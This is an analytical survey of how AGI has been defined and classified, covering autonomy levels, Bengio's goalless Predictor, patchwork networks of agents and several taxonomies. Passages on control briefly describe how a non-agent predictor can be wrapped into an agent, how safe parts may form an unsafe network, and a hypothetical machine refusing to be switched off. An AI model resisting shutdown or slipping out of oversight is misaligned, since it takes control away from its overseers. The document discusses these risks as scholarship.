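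| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

These levels describe how someone uses a system, not the system itself. The same chatbot can be a tool for a novelist who uses it to check commas and a consultant for a lawyer who uses it to summarize forty documents.

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from capability because greater capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy without requiring anyone to use it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still want to drive some of them by hand, for instance to teach a learner or because they enjoy it. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and let it act alone on some tasks but not on others.

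The top level, full autonomy, is less clear than the others. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at this level does what people want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. But a program that bids in online auctions all night is unsupervised even if it bids badly, and it is far from Exceptional AGI. Their last column is best read as a prediction of when autonomy will work well over a wide range of tasks, though developers can give a system autonomy long before then.

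### Three separate properties

In the 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes autonomy part of AGI by suggesting that the initials could stand for "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system can have any of these without the others. The table adds the self-driving taxi and the unreliable assistant to Aguirre's examples to cover the remaining combinations.

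| System | Autonomous | General | Highly competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding program | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving taxi | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable assistant that runs unsupervised | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human professional | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2025 Aguirre thought that only humans combined high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries that machines that did so could replace people entirely and would be very hard to control. He proposes the strictest legal liability for developers of such systems, and less for those who can show that a system is weak, narrow or passive.

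Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their criteria, so they would count an oracle that outperformed every human expert as a superintelligence, but Aguirre would not count it as a full AGI. Requiring autonomy makes sense if the term is meant to pick out the systems that most need regulating. Aguirre does not treat all other systems as safe, and says that an expert system for virology should probably face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive.

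### A capable system that is not an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building something like the oracle on purpose, a system called "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and it could check actions that other AI systems proposed.

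Bengio and his co-authors argue that such a system could understand agents without being one, because predicting a liar's next move is different from lying. Similarly, a historian can explain why a general attacked without wanting to attack anybody.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how training might give an AI human knowledge without human drives. An LLM learns to continue human text, and may pick up both. Their Predictor would instead treat most text as evidence about the person who wrote it. If a patient writes that a herb cured her, the training data would record that she made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately the probability that the herb did cure her. Training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world, so nothing would directly encourage the Predictor to steer events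 or please its users.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training goes wrong:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of possible Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If at most one in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. How reassuring the inequality is depends on R and C, which nobody has measured for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training gives no direct signal that favours those errors. They have not yet provided a finished method for sorting text as the design requires.

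The guarantee also covers only the Predictor. Somebody could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to make money, carries it out, and repeats. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent. Bengio and his co-authors accept this, and would put any agency the system needs into surrounding software that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which such software proposes installing a patch and the Predictor estimates the consequences before installation.

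Whether a Scientist AI could count as AGI depends on the definition. It would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, however much it knew. It might do well on many of the tests that Hendrycks and co-authors use, since most of them require only an answer. Legg's definition is harder to apply because many human tasks require agency, as Bengio and colleagues concede.

### Whether autonomy can be left out

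An accountant is no less competent because her manager must approve every payment. As with deployment, this is a good reason not to require that an AGI actually be allowed to act alone.

Whether a system could work without direction matters to a definition of AGI, because some tasks largely consist of doing so. If someone asks a system to organise a conference for 300 people but has to decide what comes next at every stage, she is organising the conference herself, with help. A definition that includes long projects therefore requires some capacity for autonomy, even if it doesn't mention autonomy.

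Long projects also demand much more reliability than short ones. As Aguirre points out, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a task of 20 steps only about half the time (0.97^20 is 0.54). With 100 steps, the figure falls to 5%. A person checking each step can correct these errors, but a system working alone must avoid them or notice and correct them itself. This calculation assumes that one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, which is often too pessimistic.

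Aguirre thinks that greatly increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to make a very general and capable system that nobody could easily turn into an agent. The short program wrapped around the Predictor suggests he is right. Two possible safeguards he mentions are limiting a system's ability to plan and building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would reduce competence as well as autonomy, since planning is a cognitive task and advice is among the most useful things an expert can give.

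He also expects commercial pressure to favour autonomy. Wages are a large part of the world economy, which is about $100 trillion a year. He describes AI companies as reasoning that an individual worker won't spend thousands of dollars a year on productivity tools, but an employer will spend that much to replace the worker. This pressure is probably real, because a system saves less labour if it needs constant supervision.

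The commercial argument for autonomy is about which systems companies will build, not what AGI means. Someone could expect every AGI to be autonomous for commercial reasons and still leave autonomy out of the definition, just as the definition of a car doesn't require a radio even though nearly every car has one.

### Pursuing goals and judging them

If a system acts by itself, it matters where its goals come from. Many definitions of intelligence leave this out because they define intelligence purely as skill at reaching whatever goals one has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this view the "instrumentality thesis" and find it in Legg and Hutter's definition. They also cite what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model", in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to serve its objectives. Russell thinks building AI on this model is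 a mistake, because people are bad at specifying their objectives completely.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could be brilliant at physics and negotiation and use both to make more paperclips.

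Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat the claim that intelligence is only skill at reaching goals as much the same as the orthogonality thesis, but the first is about what intelligence is and the second is about which minds are possible. The first implies the second almost immediately, apart from odd cases such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to represent. However, someone could accept orthogonality as a fact about machines and still think that the word "intelligence" should cover more than skill at reaching goals.

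The rival view holds that intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine machines that judge the goals people give them and object to bad ones. This view has some merit, since many people would hesitate to call the paperclip machine intelligent without adding that it was also, in some way, extremely stupid.

Whether this threatens orthogonality depends on how judging is connected to wanting. The paperclip machine could read all of moral philosophy and write an excellent essay on why paperclips are not worth a single human life, yet keep making paperclips. If good judgment only requires being able to write the essay, the machine has it and Bostrom's thesis survives, but the machine lacks good judgment if that also requires being moved by the essay's conclusion. A defender of the instrumental view will say that the machine is intelligent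 but lacks decency. A critic can answer that somebody who sees a conclusive reason to stop and feels no pull towards stopping has not fully understood it. Philosophers have argued about this question in humans for centuries, and better AI benchmarks seem unlikely to settle it.

The two views agree more often in practice than this suggests, because most instructions are vague. Suppose a hospital tells a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system deletes the names of the patients who are hardest to treat. Supporters of the rival view would say the system pursued a bad goal, but supporters of the instrumental view can also call this a failure, because the system misunderstood the goal it was given. On both views, a competent system needs a lot of judgment about what people value.

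In Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing game, an agent that understood the goal but refused to guess because it thought the game pointless would earn nothing, so their measure cannot distinguish refusal from incompetence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that people's values affect which kind of machine they want. A machine that can refuse to help with a fraud might also refuse to be switched off. This risk is a reason to be cautious about building machines that choose their own final goals, but it doesn't show that choosing goals well takes no intelligence.

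### One mind or many parts

So far "the system" has meant a single thing with a single set of abilities. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, Bostrom also attributes collective intelligence to firms, academic communities and even humanity as a whole, describing it as a capacity to solve intellectual problems together. A machine that outperforms any one person may still be far less capable than the million people it would have to compete with.

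The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to machines in 2019. In his "comprehensive AI services" model, very advanced capabilities are more likely to come from many services, each limited to particular tasks, than from one all-purpose agent. One service might design a circuit and another test it, and neither would need a goal beyond its own task.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI. The paper's main reason is economic. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper specialists, which makes it worthwhile to build software that sends each job to the right one. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. The resulting network could also get around the limits of its members, for example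 by dividing a document too long for any one of them to read.

A group of agents might become generally capable without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that skills could accumulate slowly, or that general ability could arrive suddenly when somebody introduces better coordinating software. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly warns that checking that each agent is safe does not show that the whole network is safe.

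Aguirre, by contrast, recommends composite systems as a safer alternative to AGI. He would combine components that are each far from AGI, in a way that lets people follow and control what the whole system does. The two positions are compatible, since he has in mind a system designed for oversight and Tomašev and colleagues are mainly worried about one that nobody designed. But dividing a system into parts doesn't make it safe by itself.

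### A network of specialists

Suppose a baker leaves a voice message asking whether to change her flour supplier. A planning program breaks the request into five steps and sends each to a different specialist.

1. A speech program transcribes the message.
2. A document reader finds from photographs of her invoices that she buys 400 kg a month and that the price has risen from £0.80 to £0.92 per kilo.
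3. A search program finds a rival that charges £0.85 per kilo plus £20 a month for delivery.
4. A calculator compares £368 a month with £360.
5. A writing program replies that switching would save her only £8 a month.

None of these programs could have answered her alone. But the network has so far shown only one joint ability, which does not yet make it general. The same is true of the example in *Distributional AGI Safety*, in which four agents find company filings, extract the figures, analyse the trends and write a financial report.

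Now suppose the network has thousands of specialists that together can do every cognitive task a well-educated adult can. When a request fits none of them, one program gathers examples, an ordinary training program uses the examples to make a new specialist, and another program tests it. The network does nothing until somebody sends a request.

| Definition | Is the network AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
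| Legg | Yes | It can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Shanahan | Probably | It can add new skills, if the range of things it can learn is as wide as a person's |
| Legg and Hutter | No fixed answer | It has a score like any other agent, but somebody must say what score is enough |
| Chollet | Unclear | This depends on how many examples each new specialist needs and how much its developers built in |
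| Marcus | Only if it is reliable | If each of the baker's five steps is right 97% of the time, the whole answer is right only 86% of the time |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It waits for instructions, so it is hardly "highly autonomous" |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Yes, if the parts count as one AI | It matches a well-educated adult in all ten domains |

The planning program is the weak point of the example. To break down any request, it would need to understand almost everything people ask for, so it would be odd if it could do none of the work itself. A critic could say that the planner was the general intelligence all along and the specialists were its tools. The network could instead have a planner for each field, but something would still have to choose between them. A network could therefore be general even if none of its parts comes close, but such networks may be rare in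 practice, because the easiest way to build a good coordinator is to use a model that is already fairly general.

OpenAI's wording is also ambiguous because "systems" is plural. The charter does not specify whether one system must outperform humans at most valuable work or whether many can do so collectively. If many can, thousands of autonomous specialists would count as AGI even if they never communicated, and the term would describe the state of the economy rather than any machine. Tomašev and colleagues accept a similar view for networks, and call AGI in this sense a "state of affairs".

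It would also be hard to say when a network had become an AGI. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. They admit that this may happen gradually, with no clear starting point. An observer would also have to decide which agents belong to the network, since some may join for one job and then leave.

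Some of the specialists might be people, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hired people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it gave them only narrow jobs and set the objectives itself. On their view, a network could qualify if it paid a human to inspect the baker's flour, but not if it relied on a human to decide what she needed.

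## How the dimensions have been combined into taxonomies

Taxonomies of AGI take three forms. Some sort concepts into types, as Wang does according to the respect in which a machine must resemble a human mind. Others arrange systems in levels, as Morris and colleagues do using percentiles of skilled adults. The rest place concepts on several dimensions at once.

Types are easy to remember and show roughly what someone cares about, such as paid work or the structure of the brain. But many definitions fit two types or none, and two definitions of the same type may require very different levels of performance. Levels show how far a system still has to go, but only to people who agree on the goal. They also hide differences within a level, since two systems at the same level may have opposite strengths and weaknesses. Dimensions show exactly where two definitions differ, but not which differences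 matter, and they give several answers instead of one to the question of whether AGI has arrived.

Taxonomies also differ in what they classify. A taxonomy of methods for building AGI may not help much in comparing definitions of AGI, because two people can use the same method to pursue different goals.

### Grouping by approach

In the introduction to their 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel divided approaches to AI by method into eight broad categories, including symbolic, evolutionary and neural-network approaches, and applied the same division to AGI.

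Goertzel's 2014 survey of the field also groups the ways researchers characterise general intelligence itself. The groups include the following:

- Pragmatic approaches look for practical results, as Nilsson's employment test does.
- Psychological approaches start from the abilities that psychologists find in people.
- Mathematical approaches give a formula, as Legg and Hutter do.
- Adaptationist approaches equate intelligence with adaptation, as Wang does.
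- Embodied approaches start from a body dealing with its surroundings.

The survey classifies designs separately, as symbolic, emergentist, hybrid or universalist. An emergentist expects intelligence to arise from many simple parts interacting, as in a neural network. A universalist starts from an ideal agent such as AIXI and looks for a version that a real computer could run. Separating the two groupings is helpful because someone with a psychological definition could pursue it with any of the four designs. In practice, the choices of definition and design are probably related. Wang and Goertzel write that different theoretical approaches "may embody different slants on the very concept of AGI".

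The five groups overlap because they classify definitions by different features. "Mathematical" describes a definition's form, while "embodied" describes what it emphasises, so a definition could be both. Chollet's definition, for example, is mathematical in form and close to adaptationist in content. Classifying its form and content separately is more informative than putting it in a single group.

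### A landscape with one destination

*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) tries to map the route to AGI. It came out of an October 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, and its twelve authors include Goertzel and Bach. They began without an agreed starting point or target. They settled on a target of a system that could match, and possibly exceed, the full breadth of human cognitive abilities, and used child development as the path towards it.

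The landscape has two axes, each drawn from a psychologist's work. Jean Piaget described how an individual child progresses from reaching and crawling to language, then basic logic and, in adolescence, reasoning about hypothetical events. Lev Vygotsky emphasised the role of other people. In his account, children first think aloud and later silently, parents and teachers help them do slightly more than they could alone, and each culture supplies tools such as books and calculators. Adams and his co-authors placed seven test scenarios on this landscape as milestones, without fixing a route between them.

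Children normally advance along both axes as they grow up, so the axes are not independent in people. Machines need not develop in the same order. An LLM can solve problems that Piaget would have assigned to adolescents, although it has never learned to reach for a hidden object, as infants do. It would therefore sit near the end of one axis without having gone through the beginning. This is a reason to doubt that machines should follow the course of human development, but not a reason to doubt that adult abilities are a sensible goal.

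Adams and colleagues also adopted, with small changes, twelve requirements for an AGI's design from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray. The requirements include learning continuously and taking on new tasks without a programmer's help. Adams and colleagues criticized IBM's Watson for needing such help, because it beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but would have needed substantial reprogramming to work in insurance. Another requirement, that the system "realize a symbol system", concerns its internal workings. Someone who cares only about results would accept the criticism of Watson but reject the requirement for symbols. Adams and colleagues call the list a convenient point of departure, which is fair for a group trying to cooperate on one goal, but using it to compare different goals would favour people who already shared the group's goal.

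### Combining levels with dimensions

*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) combines levels with dimensions. ("Explorting" blends "exploring" and "exploiting".) Its three levels are nested. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action here and now, given one's goals, memories and perceptions. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten more properties, including awareness, language, feelings and education. Rosenbloom then lists five other ways in which work on AI varies.

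- Humanness, from human-like intelligence to any form at all.
- Generality, from a few goals to many.
- Completeness, from one aspect of full-spectrum intelligence to all of them.
- Embodiment, which covers software agents, robots, androids and several other kinds.
- Technology, which may be neural, symbolic or a mixture.

Rosenbloom distinguishes "human-level", which describes how well a system performs, from "humanlike", which describes the form its intelligence takes. A chess engine plays far above human level but isn't humanlike.

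But the five dimensions are not all independent. Generality is one of the ten properties of full-spectrum intelligence, so no system can be complete without being general. Humanness and embodiment also overlap, because Rosenbloom defines an android as a robot with a humanlike appearance. Technology is independent of the others, but none of the seven definitions compared here mentions it, so it does not distinguish between them. Rosenbloom was describing the variety of AI research rather than of AGI definitions, so this is hardly a fault in his scheme.

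*TAGMI*, short for "a taxonomy for artificial general machine intelligence", converts dimensions back into levels. Knipper, Knipper and Karmaker Santu ask ten yes-or-no questions about a system's mechanisms, such as whether it accepts more than one kind of input, keeps learning while in use, or sets its own goals. A system's score is its share of yes answers. A ranking based on the same ten properties is meant for people who want a quick impression.

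The score loses most of the information in the answers. If one system had five of the ten properties and another had only the other five, both would score 0.5. Generality is one of the properties, so a system could score 0.9 without being general. Knipper and colleagues partly deal with this by counting the properties on which two systems differ. The two systems that scored 0.5 would differ on all ten, but a reader who saw only their scores would not know this.

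### Dimensions for comparing definitions

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare definitions directly and discuss nine choices, each of which they think involves values. The choices concern economic value, embodiment, human-like processes, generality, individual or collective intelligence, judging goals, measurability, which tasks to include, and whether to borrow Spearman's *g* from psychology.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss nine dimensions, but their summary table has only eight entries because it treats economic value as one answer to which outcomes count. That is sensible, but economic value is equally an answer to which tasks to include, so the entries for outcomes and tasks still overlap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recognise that embodiment also overlaps with the choice of tasks, and they describe many of the nine dimensions as differences of emphasis, not mutually exclusive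 positions.

In their discussion of individuals and groups, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues separate whether a group can be intelligent from whether testers should measure an agent among other agents. For example, a tester could examine a whole firm in isolation, or one person in a crowded office. Their summary table blurs this distinction. Its entry describes only the setting of the test but lists Bostrom as an example, although they had cited him for the view that groups can be intelligent.

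They also place Hernández-Orallo and colleagues among those who model AI on *g*, even though these researchers reject *g* as a measure of an individual's generality. Another reader could easily have put them on the opposite side.

The list has no entry for how a system acquires its skills or for which humans it must match. It therefore cannot be used to distinguish Legg's standard of typical people from the well-educated adult standard used by Hendrycks and co-authors, or to record Shanahan's requirement that a system be able to learn.

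### Four families of definitions

Kriuk returned to types in 2026, with four families of definitions. The last column of the table adds the closest of the seven definitions.

| Family | What makes a system AGI | Kriuk's main objection | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-breadth | It can do any intellectual task about as well as a competent human | The list of tasks has no end, and a large collection of narrow skills might nearly pass | Legg |
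| Task-transfer | It can learn any intellectual task that a human can, from a reasonable amount of experience | It is unclear whether prompting or retraining counts as learning | Shanahan |
| Capability-ensemble | It has every ability on a list, such as reasoning, planning and memory | The list is never complete, and separate abilities may not add up to general intelligence | Hendrycks and co-authors |
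| Unifying-mechanism | A single mechanism, such as a world model, produces all its abilities | Many proposed mechanisms are impossible to compute or too abstract to test | None |

The families capture real differences, and the objection to task-transfer definitions is good. Unlike the list of nine choices, Kriuk's scheme separates Legg's definition from Shanahan's. But Marcus's definition does not fit well in any family. "Flexible" suggests learning, "general" suggests breadth, and "resourcefulness and reliability" could be two items on a list of abilities. Legg and Hutter's definition seems to belong with those based on a unifying mechanism because of its connection with AIXI, but their score depends only on how much reward an agent earns, so an agent with a hundred unrelated mechanisms could score well.

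Kriuk concludes that a working definition would have to combine all four families. This does not follow, because someone may leave one out on purpose. An economist interested in jobs, for example, need not require a single mechanism.

Kriuk also proposes what amounts to a separate dimension, based on who does the adapting. He calls a system narrow if a human has to change it from outside whenever its circumstances change. By this standard, a model that could discuss every subject would still be narrow if it needed an engineer to adjust it for each new job. Kriuk accepts that a system can therefore be both very capable and very narrow. Most people would find this use of "narrow" odd, but the dimension is useful because it distinguishes systems that do the same tasks with very different amounts of human help.

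### A map with two axes

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* has the most explicit map of definitions. The map's vertical axis runs from doing tasks at the bottom to learning them at the top, and its horizontal axis runs from universal scope on the left to human and economic tasks on the right. Goldfeder and his co-authors find three clusters.

- "Adaptive Generalists" are definitions that emphasise efficient learning and generalisation in open environments.
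- "Cognitive Mirrors" are definitions that aim to reproduce human cognitive abilities over a broad range of tasks.
- "Economic Engines" are definitions that emphasise practical usefulness and economic value.

A taxonomy with only two axes is easy to take in at once. Separating learning from scope also corrects the common mistake of assuming that anyone who requires a system to learn must want a wider scope. A definition could require a system to learn only paid jobs, or to do everything without learning anything.

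The clusters are less clear than the axes. Learning sets the first cluster apart, while scope and usefulness distinguish the other two. A definition that required a system to learn paid jobs would therefore belong to both the first and third clusters. Nilsson's position in a 2005 article comes close to this. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as saying that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to perform the tasks for which people get paid, which is a test of what the system can do. Adams and colleagues quote him as calling, in the same article, for "educable systems" that can learn any of thousands of jobs. The two quotations could be reconciled by taking the employment test as Nilsson's definition and education as his method, but a reader who saw only one of them might place him at either end of the vertical axis, depending on which one it was.

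Goldfeder and colleagues consider a third axis, running from observable capability to subjective understanding. Someone at the subjective end would deny that a machine was intelligent if it felt nothing, however well it performed. They set this axis aside because it offers no test that could prove an engineer wrong. That is reasonable for measuring progress, but less so for describing what people mean by AGI, since some people do mean this and a taxonomy can record disagreements that no experiment would resolve.

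### Three criteria for rejecting definitions

After mapping the definitions, Goldfeder and colleagues judge them by three criteria. A definition must be feasible, meaning that somebody could in theory build what it describes. It must be internally consistent, which they take to mean that anything called general must really be general. And it must be assessable, with a clear measure of progress that suggests what to do next.

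Feasibility is a reasonable requirement for a research goal but not for a definition. Perpetual motion machines are well defined, and physicists need that definition to prove that nobody can build one. Assessability raises a similar problem when it includes suggesting strategies, because a definition that specified how researchers should proceed would tie AGI to a method.

The consistency criterion depends mostly on the name. If OpenAI had called its systems "highly autonomous workers", the objection that paid work is only a subset of all tasks would not apply. "Superhuman adaptable intelligence", the replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, meets the criterion partly because it does not contain the word "general".

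A more serious problem is that no definition of AGI could pass both the feasibility and consistency tests. Goldfeder and colleagues say that no system can be competent at all computable tasks, so a definition that requires this is not feasible. They also say that a system competent at fewer tasks is not truly general, so a definition with a smaller scope is not consistent. The failures in their table therefore follow from their strict reading of "general", and examining more definitions would not add evidence for that reading.

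### One definition, two failures

The table of failures has seven rows but only six definitions, because OpenAI's wording appears twice. Four rows have the verdict "not consistent", two "not feasible" and one "not assessable". In one row, Goldfeder and colleagues credit OpenAI's wording to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent because it covers only economically valuable tasks. In another, they credit it to OpenAI and call it impossible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

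Morris and colleagues quoted OpenAI's definition while reviewing other people's, and their own definition has a separate row, so the first attribution is a minor mistake. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, since a definition can fail in more than one way. According to a note below the table, some definitions do, and the table highlights only one failure for each.

Even so, the duplication shows a weakness in the method. The same people judged the same words twice and picked a different failure each time, so they apparently had no fixed rule for choosing which failure to highlight. Readers therefore cannot infer from the table that the definition by Hendrycks and co-authors, which is marked inconsistent, is any easier to assess than OpenAI's. Judging all six definitions on all three criteria would take 18 judgements, but the table has only seven. Filling in all 18 would have exposed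 the duplicate and let readers compare the definitions. These problems do not affect the map, which does not depend on the criteria.

### Choosing dimensions

The problems in these schemes suggest three tests for a set of dimensions.

A dimension should separate definitions that people dispute. The use of *g* separates few of them, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that most accounts take the same position on it. The standard of comparison is a useful dimension because people who agree that AGI must match humans often disagree about which humans.

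The dimensions should also be able to vary independently, so every combination must make sense, even if some are rare. One way to check is to try to write a definition for each combination. "A system that can learn any office job but acts only on request" makes sense, so learning and autonomy pass. "A system with every property of full-spectrum intelligence except generality" cannot be complete in Rosenbloom's sense, so completeness and generality fail. When two dimensions fail, counting both makes one difference look like two.

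Finally, two readers who classify a definition separately should get the same result, so they need to agree beforehand on what counts as part of it. Rosenbloom classes Legg and Hutter's definition as immediate intelligence with some generality added, and Goldfeder and colleagues say it emphasises ability over adaptability. Both readings fit the one-sentence version, but a reader who starts from the formula, which rewards learning, will probably place it differently.

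Counting how often two readers agree can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose that each reader has to decide whether a definition specifies anything on a given dimension, and each answers yes half the time. They would agree on about half the cases even if both were guessing. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

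If the readers agreed on 86% of the cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Goldfeder and colleagues report no such check for their map, though it would require only a list of definitions and a few readers.

### The seven definitions on six dimensions

The table below places the seven definitions on the six dimensions. Each entry is based only on the definition's wording, or on its formula if it has one, and not on tests proposed later, such as Marcus's kitchen task. "Not specified" means that the definition does not determine a position on that dimension.

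| Definition | Scope | Standard of comparison | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Embodiment | Human-like or alien cognition | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Cognitive tasks people can do | Typical people | Not specified | Physical tasks excluded | Not specified | Not specified |
| Shanahan | As broad a range of tasks as a human's | A human, for breadth | Must be able to learn | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
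| Legg and Hutter | Every computable environment | Not specified | Must learn about its environment to score well | Not specified | Not specified | Acts alone, but the environment sets the goal |
| Chollet | New tasks, which somebody must choose | Not specified | Must learn efficiently | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Marcus | "General", without a list of tasks | Human resourcefulness and reliability | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
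| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | High |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Not specified | Physical tasks excluded | Not specified | Not specified |

Of the 42 cells, 23 contain no requirement. Some entries are debatable. For example, a reader who takes Marcus's "flexible" to mean "able to learn" would fill in one more cell. Chollet's definition has no standard of comparison because it measures intelligence by degree, but ARC Prize adds a human standard when it applies the measure to AGI.

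None of the seven definitions specifies anything about human-like or alien cognition. Hendrycks and co-authors took their list of abilities from human psychology, but a system can score well on it without working like a person. The dimension would fail the first test if applied only to these seven, since it does not separate any of them. It is still worth keeping because it separates all seven from other views, such as that AGI must have the structure of a brain. The seven mostly define AGI by outcome, and with a different selection this column would have entries while others would be empty.

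Scope and embodiment go together in the table. Only Legg's definition and the one by Hendrycks and co-authors settle whether physical tasks count, both by using the word "cognitive". Under OpenAI's definition, whether a system needs a body depends on how much economically valuable work is physical. If the share were 40%, a system without a body could in principle do most of the total, but at 60% it would need a body or something that served as one. Embodiment remains a separate dimension because someone could restrict the scope to mental tasks and still hold that AGI requires a body.

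The seven definitions also divide by whether they require learning or set a standard of performance. The three that require learning, by Shanahan, Legg and Hutter, and Chollet, do not specify how well a system must do its tasks. Shanahan mentions humans, but only to indicate how broad the range of tasks must be. The other four set a standard of performance but do not explicitly require learning. The axis from doing to learning therefore divides the seven almost as neatly as the standard of comparison would, which helps explain why it seems natural.

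This split isn't logically necessary, since a definition could require a system to learn any new office job within a month and then do it as well as the median worker. People may have avoided such definitions because the standard is demanding, or because researchers who study learning and those who measure performance tend to have different interests. With only seven definitions, we can't tell whether either explanation is right.

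Legg's definition and the one by Hendrycks and co-authors differ only in the standard of comparison. Each of the other 20 pairs among the seven definitions differs on at least three dimensions, if a specified requirement and an unspecified one count as different.

The difference between Legg and Hendrycks matters when typical people and well-educated adults have different abilities. Suppose a system can handle household accounts but not calculus. It might be good enough at mathematics for Legg, because typical people cannot solve calculus problems either, but it would lose points from Hendrycks and co-authors. Two people who disagreed about whether the system is AGI would need to decide which group of humans they had in mind, because more tests would not settle the question.

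Legg and Shanahan differ on four dimensions in the table, but they may be closer than that suggests. If Shanahan also means cognitive tasks and a typical human, they differ only on the requirement to learn and on whether the system must do the same tasks as a human. Shanahan asks only for a range "as broad" as a human's. A system that could not recognise faces but could find its way by echo might be broad enough for Shanahan, but Legg would still object that most people can recognise faces.

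Legg's definition and the one by Hendrycks and co-authors both require a system to do what humans can do, so by the wording of the axes they belong at the same point on the two-axis map. They differ only in the standard of comparison, for which the map has no axis. The map also has no axis for autonomy, so OpenAI's definition would share a point with one that required the same work but allowed the system to wait for instructions.

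## What the dimensions explain in disputes over arrival and timing

A disagreement about AGI is about meaning if it would remain after both sides agreed on everything a system can do, and about facts if it would remain after they adopted the same definition. The dimensions can help only with disagreements about meaning. How much of a dispute is about meaning varies a good deal between arguments about whether AGI has arrived, forecasts of when it will, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that once depended on whether AGI had been achieved.

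### Claims of arrival before GPT-6 Astra

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" compared the LLMs of the time with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later ones are far better. On this view, the first AGI could be unreliable and soon outdated. The comparison gives great weight to scope and very little to the standard of performance, so critics who replied that the models invented facts were not contradicting it.

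*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* blames such claims on confusion about definitions. This seems unfair to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who were reasonably clear about what they meant by generality. Readers who took "AGI" to mean something that could do their jobs may have been confused.

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, went further in a comment in *Nature*. They informally defined a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they used three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest is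 revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors think the leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because hardly any human meets it.

They also argued that several other things people demand of AGI are unnecessary. The philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes these arguments in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and its readers objected to most of them. The objections correspond closely to the dimensions.

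| Dimension | Chen and co-authors | A reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Unnecessary, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Daniel Story: people's cognitive abilities include motor control, so the definition itself seems to require it |
| Autonomy | Unnecessary, since an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent | Will Conner: a general intelligence plausibly has to form new goals in new situations |
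| Acquiring skills | Efficiency is unnecessary, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one | Elisa Freschi: infants learn language from so little that they must be recognising patterns in a way LLMs do not |
| Human-like or alien cognition | Unnecessary, since people judge one another by behaviour | Tim Maudlin: knowing that a human produced an answer is relevant evidence, and using it is not a bias |

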